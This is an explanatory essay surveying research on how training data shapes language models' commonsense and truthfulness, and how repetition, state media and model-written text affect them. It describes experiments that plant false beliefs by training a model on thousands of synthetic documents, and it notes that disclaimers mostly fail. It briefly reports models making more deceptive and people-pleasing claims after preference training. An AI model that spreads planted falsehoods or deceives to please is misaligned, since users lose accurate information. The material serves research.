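The rule about overlapping dates is the same in both versions, so a missing rule can't explain the drop. Missing facts explain much of it, since the share of o1's factual statements that the database Wikidata supported fell from 95% to 69%. But o1's score for valid reasoning also fell, from 100% to 83%, which suggests that unfamiliar names can disrupt its use of a rule it applies well elsewhere. Some of the difference may come from the rewriting, because the researchers made certain questions harder by adding a step, such as naming a person born in a city instead of the city.

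### Walk or drive?

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They have to drive, because the car needs to be there. That month, Wunderlich put the question to each model ten times in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Five models answered "drive" every time, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. GPT-5 answered "drive" seven times, and 33 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, never did. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% said "drive".

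Reasoning helped some models, but not reliably. Grok-4-1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice, and the ordinary Kimi K2 was never right. In *The Carwash Test*, the newsletter writer chorrocks recorded ChatGPT 5.4 recommending a walk even in extended thinking mode.

Reporting bias would predict this failure, because advice to walk short distances is common in writing, while hardly anyone writes that a car wash requires a car. But these tests didn't count training documents, so the connection to reporting bias is an inference. Right answers can also mislead, since Perplexity's Sonar Pro sometimes said "drive" because it calculated that walking burns food energy and so causes more pollution than driving.

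Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, addressed this problem by changing the familiar question. If the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, walking is fine, so a model that has merely learned to say "drive" will fail this version. The researchers built 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the practical constraint, such as replacing a couch that is too heavy to carry with a lamp. They tested ten models in July 2026 at their default reasoning settings.

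| | Respected the constraint when it applied | Acted as if it applied when it didn't | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures. The human result is somewhat flattering, because the researchers kept only pairs on which raters agreed.)

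Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score in the first column, but in nearly a fifth of cases it also chose the cautious option when nothing required it. The models had the most trouble with constraints like the car wash one, which require an object to be at the destination. GPT-5.4 respected these constraints only 47% of the time.

### Missing knowledge or a stronger habit?

A model that recommends walking might not know that the car has to be there. Or it might know, but give more weight to the familiar link between short distances and walking. Li and colleagues separated these possibilities by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in seven open models. At each distance *d* they measured

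*s*(*d*) = log *P*(walk) − log *P*(drive),

which is positive when the model favours walking. They did this for trips to a car wash and for trips to a coffee shop. A model with no idea that the car matters should treat both trips alike. A model that treats the car as essential should favour driving to the car wash at every distance, which would keep that curve flat and below zero.

The models did neither. Both curves fell with distance in much the same way, and the car wash curve was lower by a roughly constant amount:

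*s*(car wash) ≈ *s*(coffee) + δ, with δ between −2.0 and −10.1.

The purpose of the trip counted toward the answer, but in six of the seven models it counted for less than a short distance did. Each of these six switched to driving only at some distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving throughout because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. For coffee 10 metres away, its score was only +0.9, which makes walking about 2.5 times as likely as driving. Subtracting its average shift of 2.5 gives −1.6, which makes driving about five times as likely as walking.

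Changing the prompt without adding facts can produce the right answer, which is further evidence that the model has the knowledge. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of several conditions. It was never right when given only the question, but was right 85% of the time when the prompt made it set out the situation and the task before answering. Adding details about the user's car and where it was parked raised the score to only 30%. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 attempts with the structured prompt alone. When the same instructions were placed inside two longer prompts of the kind used in products, it was right in none of 20 attempts with one and six of 20 with the other.

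Another approach is to test for the missing knowledge directly. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 impossible requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded them with numbers that invite a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 objected properly to 55% of them and GPT-5.5 to 46%; both models were released in April 2026. GLM-5.1 objected to 27%, and in another 44% it mentioned the problem but carried on with the task. The researchers selected requests that had made a strong model fail, so these rates don't apply to everyday use.

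The researchers took cases like these from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the original request. Every model then answered correctly more than 90% of the time. This resembles the gap between encoding and recall, except that here the model had already produced the relevant fact and failed to act on it. The test is weaker evidence about cases in which a model never mentioned the problem, because Wu and colleagues retested only cases in which it had.

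They also report that telling a model to check first whether a task is feasible substantially raised its score. But every request in their test was impossible, so a model could improve by objecting more often. The paired questions can detect this. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to list the conditions necessary for the goal, it respected real constraints no more often, and it acted on absent ones five percentage points more often. Asking four models to think step by step changed the difference between the two rates by at most about one percentage point.

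The evidence therefore suggests that these failures have different causes. OpenCLIP seems to lack knowledge of position and negation, since its training captions hardly mention either. On the obscure questions in CoLoTa, models mostly lacked facts about the people. In the car wash question, models usually have the relevant knowledge, but a more familiar pattern outweighs it, and adding more statements of the obvious to the training data may not fix this.

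## What happens when the popular answer is false?

People repeat popular misconceptions so often that models learn them well, whereas models can struggle with common sense because people rarely write it down. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests for imitative falsehoods, defined as false answers that are likely in the model's training text. By that definition, making a model larger should reduce mistakes that come from ignorance, such as bad arithmetic, but increase imitative falsehoods, because a larger model predicts its training text better.

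### The TruthfulQA test

TruthfulQA has 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law, conspiracy theories and fiction. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, answered some of them with familiar but false beliefs. For example, it answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack and that you may develop arthritis if you crack your knuckles a lot.

The researchers wrote questions that they expected some people to get wrong, tested them on the largest GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more without testing them on the model.

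An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" was always acceptable. The best result was 58%, from GPT-3 with a prompt that warned against common myths and told it to decline unless it was certain. The human score was 94%. When answers also had to be informative, the scores were 21% and 87%. (The human scores come from one person, who answered 250 of the questions and could search the web.)

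Larger models were generally less truthful. The table shows GPT-3's results with the ordinary prompt.

| Parameters | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 14.2% | 22.8% | 63.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.3% | 12.6% | 68.1% |
| 6.7 billion | 19.3% | 4.3% | 76.4% |
| 175 billion | 18.2% | 2.2% | 79.6% |

The largest model gave more false answers than the smallest, but it also gave slightly more answers that were both true and useful. It gave fewer answers that were true but uninformative. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The drop in uninformative answers can't explain the whole trend, because larger models also did worse when Lin and colleagues measured how much probability models gave to prepared true and false answers,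 a test that didn't allow uninformative ones.

### Imitation or confusion?

A model may give a false answer because odd wording confuses it, not because it is imitating a popular misconception. A procedure that keeps only the questions a model fails will collect both kinds. To check for this, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. GPT-3 repeated the misconception that fortune cookies come from China, but correctly said that chocolate chip cookies come from the United States. It said that a monkey's paw is a talisman that grants wishes, but that a monkey's tail helps with balance. Larger models were more truthful on these matched controls, so the form of the questions didn't cause their failures.

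The researchers also reworded the original questions. With either wording, GPT-3 answered that goldfish have a three-second memory, and overall scores hardly changed. They also tested GPT-Neo and GPT-J, a family of open models trained on similar data but not used to choose the questions. The share of true answers fell from 43.6% at 125 million parameters to 26.8% at 6 billion.

These checks make it unlikely that confusion about wording caused most of the errors. They don't show that the false answers had the largest answer share, because Lin and colleagues did not count training documents. Even if more pages correct a myth than repeat it, a model might still give the false answer because the question resembles questions on the pages that repeat the myth.

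### Objections to the test

Choosing questions that GPT-3 failed was bound to lower its score, and it also exaggerated the trend with size. On the 380 questions that the researchers hadn't tried out, GPT-3's average truth score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.26 at 6.7 billion parameters, then rose to 0.28 at 175 billion, whereas on the full set it kept falling. GPT-J was still clearly less truthful than the smallest model in its family on the untried questions, so selection accounts for only part of the trend.

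Some of the official answers are open to dispute. An outside checker disagreed with 7 of 100 sampled answers, though Lin and colleagues attribute about half of these disagreements to the checker's mistakes. Such errors are too few to explain the gap between GPT-3 and a person, but they make small differences between high scores hard to interpret.

TruthfulQA's questions have also been public since 2021, so later models may have trained on them. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) measured the effect by writing new questions to match part of the benchmark's misconceptions category. People couldn't tell the new questions from the old, and models released before TruthfulQA scored about the same on both. But some later models did much better on the public questions. Among the 20 models tested, the largest gap was 16 percentage points, and GPT-4's was 11.

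Many researchers use a multiple-choice version of the test. Several of its wrong options often said the same thing in different words, so a model could rule them out without knowing the answer. In 2025 the test's creators published *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, which offers one true and one false answer to each question. Models' scores on the two versions were closely related, which suggests that most hadn't been exploiting the flaw.

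The new version has clues too. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as their length and how many negations and hedging words they contain. Without seeing the questions, it correctly labeled 68.9% of the answers as true or false, compared with 50% for guessing. Negation helped it most, since the right reply to a question about a myth is often "no". The classifier had learned from other answers in the same test, so its success means that a model trained on some of TruthfulQA could improve on the rest without becoming more truthful, but not that models normally use these clues. Namjoo and colleagues released a reduced set of 476 questions on which the six features are almost useless.

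### Why larger models stopped doing worse

The trend with size began to reverse within about a year. Lin and colleagues later added results for three newer families of models, which all improved with size on the multiple-choice test once they were large enough. But the improvement was slow. Extending the trend for one family, InstructGPT, to 10²⁰ parameters gave a score of only 48%, compared with 95% for a person. Lin and colleagues correctly expected faster progress. By January 2025, the most capable models were generally also the best at TruthfulQA, and the test's creators judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level on the two-option version.

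They explain the reversal by arguing that a model needs both knowledge of the subject and what they call a truthful orientation. A large model has usually stored both a myth and its correction. Pretraining rewards it for producing whichever is more likely in the context, so learning the myth better can make its answers worse. Post-training can reward the correction instead, and then a larger model's extra knowledge starts to help.

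Some evidence supports this account. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before post-training and 74.0% after, so post-training added little knowledge. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), rewarding responses that people preferred significantly raised TruthfulQA scores, probably in part because the instructions for raters included the statement that "lying isn't helpful".

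Other training of this kind has made models less truthful. *More RLHF, More Trust* (2024) reports that such training lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by an average of 25%, with most of the drop coming from supervised fine-tuning. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the rate of deceptive claims when the model didn't know the truth rose from 20.9% before preference training to 84.5% after. Post-training makes a model more truthful only if the examples and raters favor true answers over ones that merely please.

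Post-training can't be the whole explanation either, because the test's creators report that recent models improve with size even before it. Better training data may have helped. Gopher, one of the model families that improved with size, was trained on text filtered more heavily for scientific and other high-quality sources. Size itself may also help beyond a certain point. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) examined 11 other tasks on which larger models had done worse, and found that performance recovered on six of them in the largest version of Google's PaLM. The suggested explanation for this pattern is that each task contains a tempting wrong task, which medium-sized models can do and small ones can't. On TruthfulQA, the tempting task would be completing a familiar saying. But models without post-training still score well below assistants of similar general ability, which is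 the best evidence that post-training matters.

### Myths that models still repeat

TruthfulQA is no longer much use for comparing the strongest models, because of its disputed answers, leakage and scores near human level. It is still hard for some models. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), an instruction-tuned model scored 61.1% on the full set when writing its own answers.

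Newer tests each cover a single subject, and their results conflict. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) used 50 myths, such as the belief that handwriting reveals personality, and found that people believed them more than LLMs did. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) used 28 statements about autism, and the models got an average of 44.8% of answers wrong, compared with 36.2% for people. GPT-4 did best of the models, with 41.6% wrong, but it dates from 2023, so newer models may do better.

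The two tests may conflict because they cover different subjects. The psychological myths come from a well-known book that debunks them, and other writers have debunked many of them too. In the autism test, the models beat people on widely debunked claims, such as that screen use causes autism. People did better on claims about feelings and abilities, such as that autistic people have no empathy. About a fifth of the participants had a close relationship with an autistic person, and could have learned from experience what writers seldom spell out. We would expect this pattern if models do well on myths that many documents correct and badly on myths that few correct, but neither test measured how many documents correct each myth.

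### What is true and what sounds true

A model can also go wrong by favouring what sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* tests for this tendency with prompts containing labelled examples. The true claims in these examples sound true and the false ones, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan, sound false, so the labels fit both a rule based on truth and one based on how true a claim sounds. The model then has to judge claims for which the two rules give different answers. These include 287 surprising truths, such as that silver conducts electricity better than copper, and 277 common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles.

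The researchers ran the test on copies of OLMo 3, an open model with versions of 7 and 32 billion parameters, that its developers had saved during pretraining. Accuracy rose and fell sharply from one copy to another, as it did with Apertus, another open model. The clearest figures come from a related test, in which the answers to the example sums in the prompt were 1, 2, 3 and so on. The model could either do the next sum or continue the sequence. The larger OLMo model got 81% of the sums right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

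Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer produced similar swings. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, most people first think the ball costs $0.10. The correct price is half the difference between the two figures, or $0.05. The researchers made 200 versions of this puzzle and of two others, and asked for only a number so that the models had no room to reason first. The smaller model mostly kept giving the intuitive answer on two of the three puzzles. The larger one switched between the intuitive and the correct answer, mainly after extensive training.

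The share of training pages that repeat a given myth can't alone explain these swings, because OLMo's developers had shuffled the text at random and that share should have stayed much the same throughout. Scores on ordinary tests were also steady, so general ability hadn't collapsed. The researchers suggest that shallow and general ways of answering compete for limited space in the network, and that the most recent batch of text determines which prevails. When they continued the training on text chosen to favour one way of answering or the other, the swings settled in the intended direction. But they did this only for the number-sequence test, so the result doesn't show whether the same method would lead a model to give true answers over plausible ones.

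A finished assistant may not show such swings, because it has had post-training and can usually reason before answering. The choice of starting copy can still matter. When the researchers gave the same mathematical post-training to a copy that had done well across their tests and to one that had done badly, the first scored 36.3% on a set of difficult science questions and the second 29.8%. The researchers did not repeat the test of misconceptions after post-training.

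### Answering as a particular kind of writer

If a model has stored both a myth and its correction, the context has to determine which one it gives. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that the model infers what kind of writer would have produced the text so far and continues as that writer would. Public health agencies and serious newspapers are reliable on many subjects and share features such as a formal style. The model can therefore treat them as one group, which the researchers call a truthful *persona*. This resembles the idea that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, except that the model can also use style to infer whether a writer is reliable.

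With two kinds of writer, the probability of a false answer is

*P*(false) = *P*(careless | question) × *P*(false | careless) + *P*(careful | question) × *P*(false | careful).

Suppose careless writers give the false answer 90% of the time and careful ones 5%. If the wording of a question makes the writer 80% likely to be careless, the probability of the false answer is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 73%. If post-training cuts the chance of a careless writer to 5%, that probability falls to about 9%. The model has learned nothing new about the subject, and its answer still depends on frequency, but only among writers of the kind it infers.

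Joshi and colleagues first tested whether a model adopts a persona before it answers. They gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, and trained a simple classifier on its internal activations. From the question alone, the classifier predicted whether the coming answer would be truthful with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that allows for unequal groups) of about 65%, which is better than chance but far from reliable. It also beat guessing within five of the six largest question categories, which suggests it was not just detecting which subjects Alpaca knew better.

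Next they fine-tuned Alpaca on 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest, which dealt with unrelated facts, and on 83 misconception questions from another collection. The table shows the percentage of answers that human judges rated truthful.

| Fine-tuning | Remaining TruthfulQA questions | Other misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 58.0% | 59.4% |
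| False answers | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Ordinary trivia | 15.2% | 45.3% |

Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality can't teach a model about the climate, so the improvement in the first column suggests a general change in how the model answers. The ordinary trivia shows that practice at answering questions isn't enough to produce this improvement. But the surface clues found by Namjoo and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that a model fine-tuned on true answers might mostly have learned to say "no". Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and added the other collection to guard against it. On that collection, the gain from training on true answers was only five points, with a margin of error of about ten. The drop after training on false answers was much larger than that margin.

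Prompting results show the same imbalance. A prompt that introduced the answers as those of a Professor Smith raised GPT-3's share of true answers from 20.4% to 58%, but most of the gain came from declining to answer. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only three points, to 21.4%. A prompt in the style of a conspiracy theorist cut that share to 10.9%. So there is good evidence that a model can take on an unreliable persona, but weaker evidence that a reliable persona brings out correct answers the model would not otherwise give.

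Joshi and colleagues trained small models on equations by invented writers to find out where personas come from. Each operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. For some writers, the training data left out one of the four operators, and the researchers tested how the model completed those writers' equations with the missing operator. When the data included other writers who were reliable with all four operators, the model gave true answers for a writer who had been reliable with three. When every writer who used all four was reliable with only some of them, the model gave false answers even for the most reliable of the writers with a missing operator. A consistent false rule can therefore compete with a true one, as in Krestnikov's experiments, but the model can learn which writers follow which rule.

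The small models also computed both answers before giving one. A classifier could read both the true and the false result from their activations, whichever kind of writer the equation belonged to. If large models work the same way, this would explain why fine-tuning Alpaca on a fifth of the TruthfulQA questions worked as well as using four-fifths, since the fine-tuning only had to change which answer the model gave. But in the small-model experiment, every equation carried its writer's name, and both meanings were equally easy to learn. A model trained on web text has to infer the writer from the text, and a myth may be simpler than its correction.

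A language model's truthful persona can be no more accurate than the writers it is learned from. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text that agrees with what most experts in a field accept. This definition works for questions like where fortune cookies come from or whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. It would not have worked for stomach ulcers in 1984, when most experts did not yet accept that bacteria could cause them.

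## Does a claim gain belief merely by being repeated?

Most popular misconceptions spread without a plan, but advertisers, campaigners and governments also repeat claims on purpose, and this works up to a point. In 1977 the psychologists Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked participants to judge whether statements were true, including false ones such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies", and had them judge a mixture of old and new statements two and four weeks later. According to *That's just like, your opinion, man*, participants rated the repeated statements as more valid than the new ones, whether they were true or false. Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations,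 which is small and varies a lot between studies. The leading explanation is that people find repeated statements easier to process and take this ease as a sign of truth. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed some statements up to 27 times and found that truth ratings rose with the number of repetitions.

Every copy of a claim in the training data moves a language model's parameters a little further toward reproducing it, whether or not the repetition feels familiar to the model.

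### Training a model on a false claim

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how far repetition can make a model believe a false claim. They used a language model to write 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, that treated one false claim as true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that had already been post-trained, on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They did this separately for 24 claims, which ranged from the plausible, such as a golfer turning down a move to a new league, to the absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance.

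The researchers say a model believes a claim if it behaves as if the claim were true. One set of documents gave the usual temperature for baking a cake as 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers then asked the model for things that depend on the temperature only indirectly, such as code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. The trained models usually applied the false claims in tasks like these. They mostly kept to the claims even when a prompt warned that their training had included something false, or when a second model argued against the claims for four turns. Models held absurd claims less firmly. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

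False answers typically began to appear after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and absurd claims needed more. The researchers also tested using fewer different documents and repeating each one more often, with the total amount of training fixed. For plausible claims, this worked about as well as using more different documents. For one absurd claim, a model that read 2,000 documents 20 times each gave the false answer 50% of the time, compared with 80% for a model that read 40,000 documents once each.

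Exact repetition can therefore be enough to make a model state a plausible falsehood. When the documents were all paraphrases of one text, the model answered direct questions in line with the claim about as often as when the documents were more varied, but it applied the claim much less in related tasks.

Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and the models adopted the claims equally well in each case. But every document about a claim agreed with it, so the models never had to choose between a reliable source and an unreliable one. The probability a model assigned to the false claim beforehand did matter, accounting for around 60% of the variation between claims on most of the tests.

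These results probably overstate the effect the same documents would have in an ordinary corpus. The documents made up half of the text in a short, final stage of training, whereas documents scattered through pretraining would be diluted by trillions of other tokens, some about the same subject.

### When the documents carry a warning

The researchers then added a disclaimer to the top of every document. A short version said that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer one also summarised the false account and pointed out which parts were wrong. Both reduced belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. The model could interpret the warnings, since it easily identified such documents as false when the researchers asked whether they were trustworthy.

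One kind of warning did work. The researchers trained the model on conversations instead of documents, and opened each by telling the model that the following facts were false but that it must pretend they were true. When they removed this instruction for testing, the model no longer gave the false answers.

A disclaimer probably does so little because it takes up only a few lines of a document that then asserts the claim for several hundred words, and the model reduces its loss by predicting all of them. Nothing in the training data shows that the claim should become less likely when the disclaimer is missing. But this doesn't explain why the pretend instruction worked, since those conversations never gave the true answer either. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction puts the model into a role-playing mode, so training changes its answers in that mode but not its ordinary ones.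 Their other tests are consistent with this idea but don't prove it. The pretend instruction helped only partly when placed at the top of documents, and a plain disclaimer in conversations again affected only the absurd claims.

### The same claim in the prompt

A model holds a false claim less firmly when the claim appears only in the prompt than when the model was trained on it. Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 prompts for each claim, each as convincing as possible, and used the best one. The prompted model applied the claim in its work much as the trained models did, but often gave it up when challenged.

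In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) looked at whether models also keep track of where a claim came from. They put false facts in a marked section of the prompt given to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the model agreed with a fact, it almost always named the prompt as its source. On simple questions, it treated the fact as its own knowledge only 9% of the time. Copies of the model trained on 10,000 documents about a fact usually presented it as their own knowledge.

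The difference also showed up inside the network. The researchers translated activations in the middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "incorrect". These terms were common when the original model processed a false fact from the prompt, but rare when a trained model processed the false fact it had learned. Training thus seems to remove a claim's source and the sense that it conflicts with other knowledge, both of which would help a reader judge it. The researchers could make the model accept facts from the prompt in the same way, but only by training it further on documents about thousands of other facts. With 10,000 such facts, the 9% rose to 86%.

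### Can debunking a claim strengthen it?

A correction usually repeats the claim it corrects. Psychologists have worried that the repetition could make a falsehood more familiar and so more believable, an outcome they call the *familiarity backfire effect*. There is little evidence for it in people. According to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, the only clear demonstration came from an unpublished study of a leaflet listing myths and facts about the flu vaccine.

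Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, ran three experiments on what should be the riskiest case, a correction that reaches people who have never heard the rumour. In one invented news report, a footballer was going to miss a match, and some readers were also told that a failed drug test was not the reason. These readers relied on the drug rumour no more than readers who had seen no mention of it, either immediately or a week later. The evidence was mixed only in the third experiment, which used reports chosen to make readers distrust the correction.

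Corrections can reverse the effect of repetition. In the studies pooled by Ye and colleagues, people who had seen a statement with some sign that it was false later rated it slightly less true, on average, than a new statement. Feedback after reading the statement worked especially well, while labelling it false had no reliable effect. Each finding rests on only a handful of results.

The disclaimer experiments show that training on a falsehood can strengthen a model's belief in it despite a warning. But those documents resembled a hoax page with a warning banner more than a debunking article, which mostly explains why the claim is wrong. An article that repeatedly states that coughing doesn't stop a heart attack gives the model the correct answer to learn. The main danger is that the model learns which words go together and misses the "not", as happened with the invented capitals described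 earlier. A debunking article is therefore probably safest when it states the truth in full sentences of its own. The risk is probably highest if it reprints the false claim at length under a brief warning.

### Measuring state media in a corpus

Governments can repeat a message on a scale few others can match. In China, the Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripted articles to print, and many of these spread to other websites. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of this material reaches training data.

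Waight and colleagues started with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and added 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes approved content. They then compared five-word sequences to find documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, whose wording overlapped extensively with these texts. People who checked the matches generally suspected copying.

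About 3.1 million of the 189 million documents in the Chinese collection matched, or 1.64%, which is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The overall percentage understates the material's importance for political questions, because between 3% and 24% of documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions matched, depending on the name. Documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate. Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the material.

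Waight and colleagues looked for traces of the same material in commercial models by giving them the first ten words of 1,000 distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of the rest of the Chinese corpus.

Censorship can affect the share of documents supporting each answer as much as publication does. Suppose 50 documents praise a leader and 50 are critical. Publishing another 50 favourable ones raises the favourable share to 67%. Deleting 40 of the critical ones raises it to 83%, and doing both raises it to 91%. A search for copied text can detect the additions but not the deletions.

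### How the language of the question changes the answer

If state media influence a model's answers, the influence should be greatest in the language those media use. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language and had nine research assistants compare them without knowing the original language of each. For questions about China, the assistants chose the answer originally given in Chinese as more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For other questions, they chose it about half the time.

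When a language model judged the answers, larger models showed a bigger difference. The Chinese answer was judged more favourable in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, and in 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The same tendency appeared with questions that real people had asked chatbots or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

They also tested 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a particular language. When a country's press was less free, models described its government more favourably in its own language than in English. Where the press was freest, the language made little difference or the answers in the country's own language were slightly more critical. These audits used models from 2023 and 2024, but the researchers got similar results with models that were current when the paper appeared.

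None of this proves that state media caused the difference. People writing in Chinese may be more favourable to China for other reasons, and countries with little press freedom differ from freer ones in many ways.

### Evidence of a causal effect

To test causation, Waight and colleagues further pretrained Llama 2 13B, an open model with little Chinese in its training data, on one of three sets of Chinese documents. The first contained scripted news. The second contained other news from state-controlled media, matched to the first by topic and date. The third was a random selection from CulturaX with the state material removed. They then gave each resulting model the same kind of English post-training.

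All three sets made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to the government, so some of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. But scripted news had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on 64,000 random documents both answered that it was, but the one trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country. The effect carried over most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese, but it also appeared in English.

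This is good evidence that such text can shift a model's answers, but weaker evidence of how much it has shifted those of commercial models, whose developers mix it with far more text and apply their own post-training. The experiment also doesn't isolate repetition. Scripted articles may have had a larger effect because they reuse the same phrases, or because they praise the government more. Waight and colleagues suspect that consistent phrasing makes a message easier for a model to learn, but comparing the two kinds of news can't separate the effect of phrasing from that of content.

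### Do models favour their home countries?

A model's country of origin matters too, though models don't always favor their own country's leader. Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, asked models from four companies to rate six world leaders from 1 to 5. DeepSeek, from China, rated Xi Jinping higher than the three Western models did, and higher in simplified Chinese than in English. Yet it consistently rated French president Emmanuel Macron above Xi. Mistral, from France, didn't rate Macron higher than the other models did.

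In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) used a less direct method. They had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then had each model judge how positive its own descriptions were. Ratings varied with both the language and the region where the model was built. For example, models prompted in Chinese leaned toward China, and models prompted in Russian were more critical of the West. Buyl and colleagues caution that the two influences are hard to separate, because developers in a region also tend to use more text in its language.

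Such differences don't have to come from training data. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* points out that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. Chang and colleagues found signs of this in DeepSeek's thinking, which mentioned the need to avoid sensitive topics when rating Xi. This explanation works less well for GPT and Claude, since American companies build them. Their differences between languages are more likely to reflect the text they learned from.

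A favourable opinion can lead to factual errors. When Chang and colleagues instructed DeepSeek and GPT-4o to hold a higher opinion of a leader, the models agreed more with flattering falsehoods about that leader, such as the claim that Vladimir Putin rides bears. GPT-4o's agreement with hostile falsehoods changed much less, perhaps because its developers had trained it to avoid attacks on people.

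An organisation may not need a state's resources to influence a model, because even a few planted documents can matter in a very large corpus.

### When models write the training data

Models can also multiply a claim by accident, because people publish model-written text that developers may later collect as training data. If a model learns a claim from ten documents and then writes a thousand articles repeating it, the claim's answer share rises, but the effective number of independent reports is still at most ten.

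Meanwhile, rare content can disappear. Suppose an ideal learner matches the frequencies in its corpus exactly, then writes a new corpus of the same size for the next model. A fact that appeared once in the old corpus would appear once in the new one on average, but it has about a 37% chance of not appearing at all. If it is missing, the next model can't learn it or pass it on. Repeating the process raises the probability of loss to 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. A fact that began with a hundred copies would almost certainly survive all ten.

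Researchers call this kind of decline *model collapse*. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) brought it to wide attention. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when each model trains only on the output of earlier ones. Some losses happen by chance because samples are finite. Errors also build up because a network can't represent every detail of its data and because training is imperfect. In earlier experiments with image generators, summarised in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), rare kinds of image vanished after five to ten rounds.

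Developers can also train on a mix of human data and model output, and later research has concentrated on such mixtures. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) reviews two remedies: adding fresh human data in every round and keeping all the earlier data instead of replacing it. Researchers disagree about how well these work. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites proofs that training stays stable if the share of real data remains high enough. It also cites a result in which collapse persists despite mixing, and an argument that keeping the old data only delays collapse.

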